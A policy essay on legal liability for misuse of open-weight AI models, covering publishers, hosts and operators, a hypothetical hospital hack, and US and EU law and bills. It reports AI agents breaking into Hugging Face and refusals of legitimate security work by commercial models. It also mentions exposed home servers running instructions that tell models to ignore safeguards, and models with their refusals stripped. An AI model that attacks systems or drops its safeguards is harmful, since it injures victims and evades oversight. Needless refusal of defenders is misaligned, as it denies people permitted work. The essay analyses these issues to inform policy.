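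Once a host knows a model's parent, it can *carry warnings* from the parent's page to every derivative. GitHub similarly alerts the owners of software projects that use a component with a known flaw, and it reported in 2018 that they were fixing about 30% of the flaws within seven days of an alert. A warning about a model would probably have less effect, except on operators who hadn't realised what the original could do. In the example case, C had no warning to carry over because A never disclosed its finding.

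Scanning works well for a different problem, model files with hidden code that attacks whoever opens them. OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository* describes a fake model, supposedly from a genetic testing company, that secretly searched for passwords to cloud computing accounts. People had downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed. Hugging Face now scans for such code with a tool from the security company Protect AI, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

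These scans don't reveal what a model has learned. To find that out, a host would have to run and test it, which is impractical for all of the more than 3 million models on Hugging Face. The host could test a few hundred of the most downloaded models, or start with those whose pages advertise attacks. A text search will find the models that advertise attacks, so they need hardly any testing.

Removal is the strongest measure, but users can upload a removed model elsewhere. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Its users organised an effort to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded thousands to Hugging Face. A host can block exact copies of a file it has removed, but compressing or slightly retraining the model produces a different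 file that the block won't catch.

Users can also pass copies directly to each other. The largest open-weight models are about 1.4 terabytes when compressed and take some 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, while a small model of 4 gigabytes takes about five minutes. Removing a model from a site still makes it harder to find and breaks applications that fetch it automatically, so removal should deter casual users much more than organised criminals.

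### Does Nvidia's purchase change anything?

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale had not closed by December 6, when CBS News interviewed Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue (*Transcript*, 2026). Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) says it is expected to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is reportedly investigating the deal on competition grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*.

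Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face will not change the site's legal position on models that other people upload, because liability under Section 230 and the Digital Services Act depends on what a site does with content, not on who owns the site. Nvidia is already responsible, as publisher, for the more than 500 models of its own that it has released on Hugging Face. After the sale, Hugging Face may find it harder to argue that someone else provided those models, especially if Nvidia merges the two businesses.

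The practical effects may matter more. Nvidia could pay for far more testing than Hugging Face can today, and injured people will have a richer company to sue. Nvidia also sells the chips that run these models, so it has a commercial reason to keep as many models as possible available. It has promised that people can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, which is meant to reassure developers who use rival chips. A court is unlikely to read that as a promise to keep attack tools online.

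### Are existing cyber laws enough?

In September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into his company, Delangue said he thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient to govern AI (Bolt 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, on the conservative news site Townhall). The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that he does want mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, but stopped short of backing a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down a model that is out of control.

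There is a good case for his view about the attacker. E commits a crime by breaking into the hospital, whether or not E uses AI, and a new AI offence would add little. If E is in a country that won't extradite, E has little to fear from existing law or a new offence. Existing law does much less about people who supply the tools. US federal law has no general offence of distributing hacking tools, and helping a criminal is normally an offence only if the helper intended to help.

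People who worry about open weights think punishment after an attack comes too late. Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that safety advocates expect worse attacks once open models, whose safeguards can be removed, are as capable as the closed ones that broke into Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is another matter. His narrower point is more relevant to hosts because they control which models they offer, but it doesn't settle whether the law should require more of them.

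### Site C before and after a complaint

Suppose that, before the attack, a security researcher tells C that B's version helps people break into hospital networks.

| Law | Before the complaint | After the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| US civil law | Section 230 probably blocks F's claim | It probably still does, unless C broke a promise or had a duty to warn |
| EU Digital Services Act | C need not search for dangerous models | C must decide on the complaint, but must remove the model only if it is illegal |
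| UK Computer Misuse Act | C almost certainly lacks the belief needed for an offence | A prosecutor could use the complaint as evidence of what C believed |
| UK offences on sexual image generators | Do not apply | Do not apply |

In the United States, C could legally do nothing, but it should be careful how it replies. If it promises the researcher that it will remove B's version and then forgets, someone who relied on that promise might have a claim. F probably would not, because F had never heard of C.

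If a court decided that Section 230 doesn't cover weights, F would have to prove negligence, and the complaint would matter a great deal. C had no particular reason to suspect B's version among millions of models until it received the complaint. It then knew of a specific danger and could have restricted the page in minutes. F would still have to prove causation, which could be difficult because D may have downloaded the model before the complaint.

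In Europe, what C must do depends on what the complaint contains. A test showing that B's version can attack hospitals proves that it is dangerous but not that it is illegal. C could leave it online and keep the safe harbour, although its own policy might call for removal. If the complaint also included an advertisement in which B offered the model to people who wanted to attack hospitals, C could see without much legal analysis that B was probably supplying a criminal tool, and would have to act quickly to keep the safe harbour. Losing it would not automatically make C liable, because F would still need a claim under national law.

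C can more easily defend hosting A's original version, because A released it for general use with its refusals in place. C would have no obvious legal reason to remove that version even if the researcher had discovered what A found in testing.

C would have a more urgent duty if the researcher also sent evidence that someone was currently using the model to attack a hospital. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities, even if the model is legal.

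## Should hosts and operators carry the burden instead of the publisher?

Operators should carry part of the burden, but they cannot carry all of it in the publisher's place. An operator can see and stop misuse on its own service, which a publisher cannot do once the weights are out. But operators have no control over people who run the weights themselves, and nobody knows how much of the misuse happens that way. Hosts can add warnings and restrict downloads, but they don't see what anyone does with a model after downloading it.

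### What an operator can see and stop

An operator such as D can check identities, screen requests, keep logs and close accounts, and these measures catch different kinds of misuse. Screening can block a customer with a clean record who asks for ransomware, and an identity check can stop a banned customer from returning with a new email address. Logs can reveal an attack split into hundreds of harmless-looking requests, and they may later be F's only evidence of what happened.

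A cloud company that only rents out computers knows much less. It can see who pays and how much computing power they use, but it normally doesn't read what they run. If D rents machines from it, the cloud company could shut down D's whole service but would struggle to identify E among D's customers.

Operators also affect what customers get. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied request logs and response times from late 2025. They found that services selling nominally the same open-weight model differ in the variant they run, how much text they accept and how reliable they are, and that each service changes over time. They didn't study safety, but their results suggest that a publisher's tests may not describe exactly what an operator sells.

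### What law and contracts require of operators

American law requires little of an operator whose customers might misuse a model. The operator must obey sanctions, which bar it from serving certain people and countries, and it owes the same duty of reasonable care as any other business. A few statutes go further for particular services. California's SB 243 requires anyone who offers a companion chatbot to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, whoever trained the underlying model. No comparable federal statute requires operators to look for customers planning cyberattacks.

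In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or held accounts (Justia, 2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

Even if the department had finished the rule, it might not have covered companies like D. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the rule's definition of a covered service as one that lets customers run software "that is not predefined". That describes renting a computer, but customers who can only send questions to D's model don't choose the software, so the rule would probably have applied to D's cloud provider instead of D. The rule would also have left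 out American customers.

Export controls now require some data centres to know more about their customers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers data centres that give companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo remote use of large numbers of advanced chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around restrictions on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence above a total of 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, lets some chips go to China only if the buyer screens remote users.

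These rules depend on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, so they do little about E. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3. If those were H100s, running the entire model would use less than a tenth of the November threshold, and an attack on one hospital would use far less.

The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud companies to protect their own systems and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to check whether a customer is using a model to attack someone else.

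Contracts may eventually do more than these laws. Under a clause in Kimi K3's licence quoted by Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

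Moonshot seems to have written the clause to earn money, but a publisher could use the same kind of agreement to require screening, logs and quick reports of serious misuse. It could also send signatories warnings that it would not post publicly. But the agreement would not cover small operators, and a company that sells access to models without refusals is more likely to be small. The licence, posted on Hugging Face, also exempts internal use, so a company that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement.

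Operators in turn make contracts with their customers. Databricks, which sells access to Kimi models, makes customers responsible for complying with its terms. Such terms give an operator grounds to close a customer's account or sue the customer, but they don't bind anyone the customer injures.

### How much use passes through operators?

Operators run open-weight models at large scale. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that the operator Together AI handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month and its competitor Fireworks more than 40 trillion a day. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running models themselves. Fireworks says that over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, so an operator often runs a model the original publisher has never tested.

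The best public data on how people use these models comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many operators. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, about as many as Fireworks says it handles in two and a half days. MIT Sloan estimates that OpenRouter accounts for about 1% of worldwide spending on running AI models, and notes that its users are unusually willing to use open models.

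None of this includes models that people run on their own machines. *State of AI* found that small models, those with fewer than 15 billion weights, were losing share. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, objects that people choose small models because they run on an ordinary computer, so OpenRouter's records miss much of their use. The objection is sound, although Mozilla.ai sells a product for tracking local use.

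Outsiders can find some privately run models because their owners have exposed them to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by security researchers at SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, searched for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models at home. It found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 32% were on large cloud companies' networks and another 32% were on home and telecom networks. The researchers could not classify the network for between 16% and 19% of the machines, depending on the method.

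At least 201 machines ran standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, and there may be more, because the researchers could read only some of the instructions. Strangers could also use many of the exposed machines without logging in, so the operator of a model an attacker uses may not know they are an operator. Someone who set up a model at home and changed one setting by mistake has no abuse team and may never look at a log.

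The study cannot show how many more people run models without exposing them. The harm operators could prevent also depends on their share of misuse, such as a gang writing ransomware, rather than their share of all use, which includes banks summarising documents. Criminals have more reason than banks to avoid a service that keeps records, so operators probably handle a smaller share of misuse than of all use, at least for models small enough to run at home. For the largest models, most attackers would need an operator, like most other users.

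### The argument that responsibility should follow control

*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) is the best-known argument for spreading the burden. Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, free software for building websites, argues that publishing weights divides control among several parties, and that each should answer for the decisions it controls. A product builder, for example, decides what data and tools the model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions.

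He draws on his experience with Drupal. If someone builds a fraudulent website with it, the site's owner is responsible, and the Drupal project isn't responsible merely because its code was used. But the project controls how it handles security flaws. When someone reports one privately, it prepares a fix before publishing an advisory, so honest site owners have time to protect themselves.

Buytaert also compares AI with driving. Carmakers must meet safety standards, and drivers must pass a test. In many states, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then injures someone. Each rule applies to whoever could have prevented the harm at a particular moment.

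He doesn't discuss operators separately, but the bar is a good model for one. A bar must stop serving a customer who is visibly and dangerously drunk, but it need not investigate every customer's plans. D could similarly be liable for continuing to serve E after E's requests plainly showed an attack on a hospital. American law already has a related rule called negligent entrustment, under which someone can be liable for giving a dangerous thing to a person they know or should know is likely to misuse it.

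Unlike a bartender, who can hardly avoid seeing the customers, an operator can choose to keep no records. If D were liable only for what it noticed, it would have a reason not to look. Liability would have to extend to what a reasonable operator would have noticed, which in practice requires operators to do some screening.

Under Buytaert's principle, publishers still answer for testing and for the decision to release. If responsibility instead depended on who had control at the moment of the attack, a publisher could avoid responsibility by giving up control, which is the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan. A knew what it was giving up when it published the weights, so it should answer for that decision even though it could do nothing later.

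He would let governments block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he thought one eventually would. He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable. An attack that injures one patient falls well short of that, so in a case like F's he would rely entirely on each party's duties.

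### When the publisher is abroad, anonymous or broke

There is also a practical argument for moving the burden. Suppose A is a company in Beijing and F lives in Ohio. F may still be able to find and sue D.

F would first have to deliver the lawsuit to A. China accepts American court papers under an international treaty, but only through a central government office, and delivery can take many months. F would then have to persuade the Ohio court that it has power over A. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey injured his hand in a machine made in England. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer in New Jersey, because it had sold its machines through an independent American distributor and had not directed its business at that state.

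A could likewise argue that it posted the weights for the whole world and did not direct them at Ohio. F would have a stronger reply if A also sold its paid service in Ohio. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed people to sue Ford in states where it did extensive business, even though it had first sold the particular cars elsewhere.

Obtaining evidence is another obstacle. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign courts data stored in China. F's case depends heavily on A's internal tests, which A might be unable to hand over, or might use the law as an excuse to withhold.

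Even if F won, the American judgment would have no automatic effect in China, because the two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments, beginning with a California one that a court in Wuhan recognised in 2017, but F could not rely on that. F would do better to look for money that A has in the United States. If American operators owe A licence fees, a court may be able to order them to pay F instead. A licence like Kimi K3's could therefore make a foreign publisher easier to sue and to collect from.

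The litigation over Chinese drywall shows how long it can take to collect damages from a foreign company. In the mid-2000s, American builders installed the wallboard in thousands of homes, where it gave off sulphur gases that corroded wiring. One manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, ignored the first lawsuits. In 2010 a federal judge awarded seven Virginia families about $2.6 million. Taishan then argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it, lost, and failed to appear at a hearing about its assets. In 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million to settle with a large group of owners. Injured people can collect in such cases, but these owners had thousands of fellow claimants and waited about ten years.

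Getting compensation from an anonymous publisher is harder still. F could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order C to hand over the account's email address and connection records, but these might identify a student with no money, or nobody. A small laboratory might be easy to find but go bankrupt. F would then wait with the other creditors for a share of whatever remained.

When an injured person cannot recover from the manufacturer, product liability law sometimes lets them recover from the seller. A Texas statute normally protects sellers that did not make the product, but it removes that protection if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The EU's rules on importers have a similar purpose.

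Courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable for defective products that other companies sell through them. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery bought on Amazon exploded and badly burned the buyer, and the Hong Kong company that sold it did not appear in court. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, partly because it might be the only company in the supply chain that an injured buyer could reach. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler in Texas swallowed a battery from a remote control, and the seller could not be found. The Supreme Court of Texas held that Amazon was not a seller under the state's law because it had never owned the remote.

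C resembles Amazon in these cases, except that C charges nothing for the download. D's position is weaker than Amazon's because D sells its own service and chose the model. But a court would still have to treat D's service as a product before any of these rules could help F.

Holding an operator liable when courts can't reach the publisher would give operators a reason to ask for test results before offering a model. A publisher in Beijing can ignore an Ohio court more easily than it can ignore such requests from its largest American customers. The rule might still seem unfair to an operator that could not have learned from the documentation what the publisher had found.

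### What operators cannot do

Only the publisher can act before release, by filtering the training data, postponing the release or giving hospitals early access. Özcan and colleagues note that, because misuse of open weights is hard to monitor after release, the EU's Code of Practice encourages publishers to concentrate on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warning companies further along the supply chain of risks.

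An operator also depends on what the publisher tells it. D could screen for ordinary signs of hacking, but without A's finding it could not screen for the particular attacks this model was good at. If the law put all the burden on D, A would have less reason to test for those attacks.

Closing E's account also doesn't stop E from using the model elsewhere, and strict rules for operators could increase private use. Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards "shadow infrastructure", offshore providers and illegal supply chains unless they have an acceptable supervised alternative. The evidence comes mainly from other kinds of restrictions. American prosecutors, for example, broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.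 Neither example shows how many attackers would move if operators began screening, but both suggest that some probably would.

Gomes proposes a hardware solution to the problem of private machines. Chips could carry a mechanism that proves what kind of work they are doing and limits large jobs that lack such proof. This might work for a new data centre, but it would not cover the chips people already own, and a check on large jobs would miss a small model running on a laptop. It would also put a monitoring device in the computers of people who have done nothing wrong. Gomes acknowledges the difficulties of older hardware and civil liberties, and accepts that liability gives companies a reason to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse.

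### Which precautions are worth their cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later refined the test, asking which party is best placed to compare those costs and act on the result.

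An invented example shows why the burden for open weights may belong on more than one party. Suppose a model would cause expected harm of 100 if nobody took precautions. The publisher can prevent 40 of that harm by spending 15 on testing, filtering and early warnings. Operators can stop half of the misuse that passes through them by spending 8 on screening.

If 60% of the misuse passes through operators and screening prevents half of the harm from it, screening alone prevents 30 of the 100 in harm. If the publisher's precautions have already reduced the harm to 60, screening prevents half of 60% of that, or 18. That is more than the 8 that screening costs, so both precautions are worthwhile.

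If only 20% of the misuse passes through operators, screening reduces harm by just 6 once the publisher has taken its precautions, which is less than the screening costs. Each total in the table is the cost of the precautions plus the remaining harm, so lower is better.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Total if 60% passes through operators | Total if 20% passes through operators |
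|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Publisher only | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| Operators only | 8 | 78 | 98 |
| Both | 23 | 65 | 77 |

With a 60% share, operators spend 8 to prevent 30 units of harm, or about 0.27 a unit, while the publisher spends about 0.38. But the publisher can prevent more harm in total, so if only one of them could carry the burden, it should be the publisher. A search for the single cheapest avoider could pick the wrong party here, and it would certainly miss the better result of using both.

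Screening by operators breaks even when about 27% of the misuse passes through them if the publisher has taken precautions, and at 16% if it has taken none. The case for placing the burden on operators is therefore stronger when the publisher is careless or beyond the law's reach.

The example also assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. At the 60% share, if more than about 55% of the harm that screening blocks happens elsewhere instead, the harm prevented falls from 18 to below 8, and screening is no longer worth its cost. Another assumption is that the publisher's precautions reduce misuse equally everywhere. If they mostly stop casual users who depend on operators, operators will have less misuse left to prevent.

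Nobody has measured any of these quantities well, and they will differ between models. Screening by operators is much more attractive for a model the size of Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. For a model that fits on a laptop, nearly all useful precautions have to come before release.

In theory, it might not matter much whether the law holds operators or publishers liable, provided they make contracts with each other. Liable operators could pay publishers for better tests, and liable publishers could require operators to screen. Moonshot and a large operator can negotiate such terms, but A could not have negotiated with D, because A had never heard of D.

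### What screening costs honest users

*Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, which promotes Fireworks AI's service for the model, quotes a customer who values the company's "Zero Data Retention" assurance. Many businesses want this assurance because their requests contain patients' records, legal advice or unpublished code. A duty to keep full logs would remove this option and create a store of secrets that hackers could steal. In Europe, data protection law also limits how much personal information a company may keep and for how long.

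An operator can screen requests without storing them all, using software that checks each one as it arrives and saves only those that look dangerous. The operator can also keep billing records, which show when a customer used which model, without keeping the text. This protects most customers' privacy, but it will miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests, and F would have much less evidence. Keeping full logs for a short period, then deleting them unless somebody reports an incident, seems a reasonable compromise for higher-risk models, but it would be excessive for a model that translates menus.

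Identity checks burden some users more than others. A company can usually show its registration papers, but a journalist in a hostile country or a student without a credit card may not be able to identify themselves safely or at all.

Rules for operators also affect competition. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, according to Willison, most at the same price for input. Companies selling nearly the same thing can't easily absorb a large new expense. If every operator needed a team of investigators, business would move to the largest cloud companies, some of which also sell closed models. Duties that grow with a company's size or a model's danger would reduce this problem but would leave gaps among small operators.

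Burdens on publishers can limit competition too. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy might protect those laboratories from competitors without making anyone safer. Operators can at least pay for precautions more easily than publishers of free weights, because they can add the cost to their per-token prices.

### When safeguards stop a defender

In July 2026, screening by commercial model providers hindered a security investigation by one of their customers, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the break-in by OpenAI's agents from a log of more than 17,000 events. The analysis required sending those models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not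 name the American model it had tried.

Hugging Face switched to Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2, ran it on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, left the company. The model has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), so a small clinic could not easily have done the same.

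A closed developer's experiment had caused the attack, and an open-weight model helped to investigate it.

Honest programmers seem to run into these safeguards fairly often. In its *Kimi K3* model card, Moonshot AI reports testing several models on 80 programming tasks, some of them related to security. Claude Fable 5 refused or fell back in 14 of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. Moonshot designed the test and competes with the developers of both models, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

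Hugging Face has a stake in open weights, and one incident can't show whether they help defenders more than attackers. The company writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to choose a capable model before an attack happens and be ready to run it themselves.

The incident is a better argument against screening requests by content alone. An investigator and an intruder may send the same malicious code, and no filter can reliably distinguish them by the code alone. An operator could verify in advance that an account belongs to a hospital's security team and relax the filter for that account. Identity checks seem more intrusive, but they might let an operator block less. This would help only defenders who arranged verification before they needed it, and operators would decide who counts as a defender.

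A strict liability rule for operators would probably make the problem worse. An operator would be liable when it let an attacker through, but rarely when it refused a defender whose hospital then stayed offline for another day, so operators would refuse too often. In the worked example, if the harm to defenders from mistaken refusals exceeded 10, it would cancel the whole net benefit of screening, even when 60% of the misuse passes through operators. A negligence rule is more forgiving, since an operator that screened sensibly and was deceived would have a defence.

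### Making several parties liable together

The law can hold both A and D liable. Under *joint and several liability*, F can collect the whole award from any liable party. Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. Some American states use an intermediate rule: if one party cannot pay, the others split its share in proportion to their fault.

Suppose F wins $10 million, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to E, 30% to D, 10% to B and 10% to A. Nobody can collect from E or B.

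| Rule | What D owes F | What A owes F | What F receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | $10 million |
| Unpaid shares divided between D and A | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |

The rules differ mainly in who bears the loss when E cannot pay. Under several liability, F bears it, despite being the only person in the case who did nothing wrong. Joint liability moves the loss to D and A, and if D is also bankrupt, A could owe $10 million despite having only 10% of the fault. Publishers would understandably call this unfair. Joint liability would put the most risk on companies with rich parents and little on careless companies with no assets.

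Many states have compromised. In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if it bears more than half of the responsibility. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If $4 million of F's award were for economic losses and $6 million for pain and suffering, A could owe up to $4.6 million, which is all of the $4 million plus its 10% share of the $6 million.

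The third Restatement suggests a special rule for crimes. A defendant who negligently failed to protect someone from the *specific* risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. D would therefore owe E's 50% too if D's mistake was ignoring signs that E was attacking hospitals. F could make the same argument against A, which had tested for that very risk, but A had no relationship with E and no chance to stop E in particular.

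Joint liability also gives the parties reasons to watch each other. An operator that might have to pay a bankrupt publisher's share will want to know whose models it is running. A publisher can insist that operators carry insurance if it has contracts with them, but it cannot do this when strangers download its weights, and joint liability may then lead it to stop publishing altogether.

None of these rules helps F if neither A nor D can pay. D could be a small company with rented computers and no savings, so moving the burden to operators does not guarantee that F will receive anything. States deal with the same problem among drivers by requiring them to carry insurance. A similar requirement for operators above a certain size would help F more than a larger claim against a company with no money. Insurers might find it hard to price this coverage, though, because they have so few past claims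 to go by.

Joint liability requires each party to be liable individually, so combining F's weak claims against A and D doesn't strengthen them. F must still prove that both A's and D's failures contributed to the injury.

### How the arguments apply to A, C and D

D was arguably the party best placed to prevent this attack. It chose a model with its refusals removed, sold access to E, and could have read E's requests. If E spent three days asking for help with a named hospital's network and D had no screening, a jury could easily find D careless. But if E posed as a security tester hired by the hospital and produced convincing documents, D may have acted reasonably.

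D would answer that E could have used the model elsewhere. That defence is stronger if B's version is small enough to fit on a gaming computer, because E could have run it at home the same evening. If it needs 64 specialist chips, E would have had to find another operator willing to sell access without asking questions. Section 230 is a less promising defence for D than for C because D's own computers generated the answers, but courts have not settled how the statute applies to AI output.

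C could have prevented much less, because it could not see E's requests or retrieve D's copy. It would make little sense to make C carry A's burden just because C is easier to find. A host held responsible for millions of models it cannot test would probably stop accepting them from strangers.

A remains responsible for what only A could do, which here was to tell D what to look for. Because D did not know of the finding, A should bear more of the fault and D less. If D had known of the finding and ignored it, D should bear more and A less.

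Suppose E had downloaded B's version from C and run it at home. D would not have been involved, so there would have been no logs and no chance to interrupt the attack. If the law had moved the whole burden to operators, F could have sued only E, and A would have had no legal reason to act on what it found.

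## What would the laws now proposed change?

The main bills before Congress would let the US government have the most capable models tested before release and block dangerous ones. Once an open-weight model is released, no one can keep it out of criminals' hands, so such a law could prevent attacks that a court could otherwise only compensate victims for. It would do little for someone already injured. Other proposals would make a publisher like A easier to sue, even when someone else had modified its model, but none had become law by early December 2026.

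Bills introduced in the current Congress lapse on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses.

### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much tougher bill than SB 53. It was written by State Senator Scott Wiener and covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to stop these models from causing or materially enabling "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down.

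Supporters of open weights objected that nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded. The legislature responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. The duty of care was broader and covered versions modified by other people, unless the modifier had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Removing refusals takes far less computing power than that, so the publisher of a covered model would have remained responsible for a version like B's. But only the state could have enforced that duty, and F would have gained no new right to sue.

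Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act resulted from that shift.

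### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public argument about open weights in general. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, says OpenAI and Google signed days late, after people noticed their names were missing. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign.

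Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement Anthropic published that month. He opposed banning legitimate American businesses from using open models. He argued that these businesses are unlikely to be the criminals who misuse such models, and that a ban would mainly protect US developers from competition. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Biology worried him most, since an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years to deliver.

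Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The same test could still stop many more open models than closed ones, because a closed developer can pass by adding filters and monitoring its customers, whereas a publisher of weights has to show that the model would be acceptable without those safeguards. In a headline about open models, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good", which overstates Amodei's position on testing.

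Amodei also conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. If the test applied only to American publishers, E could download a Chinese model instead.

### Reviews without a statute

The US government already reviews some models before release. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June, as a voluntary framework for these reviews. In practice, the framework may not be very voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" based on criteria it had not specified.

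*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. A publisher in A's position therefore couldn't predict whether a finding like A's would stop its model's release, and might reasonably worry that volunteering the finding would do so.

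### The bills that could block a release

Three bills would write government control over model releases into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the news site Transformer, compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

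The **MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, is the clearest licensing scheme. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would evaluate the model. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Such monitors could see A's test results before release, but afterwards they would know no more than A about how people were using the weights.

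The **SAFE AI Act** would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on December 2. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could also make developers limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. Maloy is a Republican, which made this the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties.

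The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that delay the draft's biggest problem. It is especially serious for open weights, because the government could not recall a model published in the meantime.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards, but the government could still block a model. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original version, H.R. 9925, on July 23, but Obernolte had not formally joined the revision by December 4. The original was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

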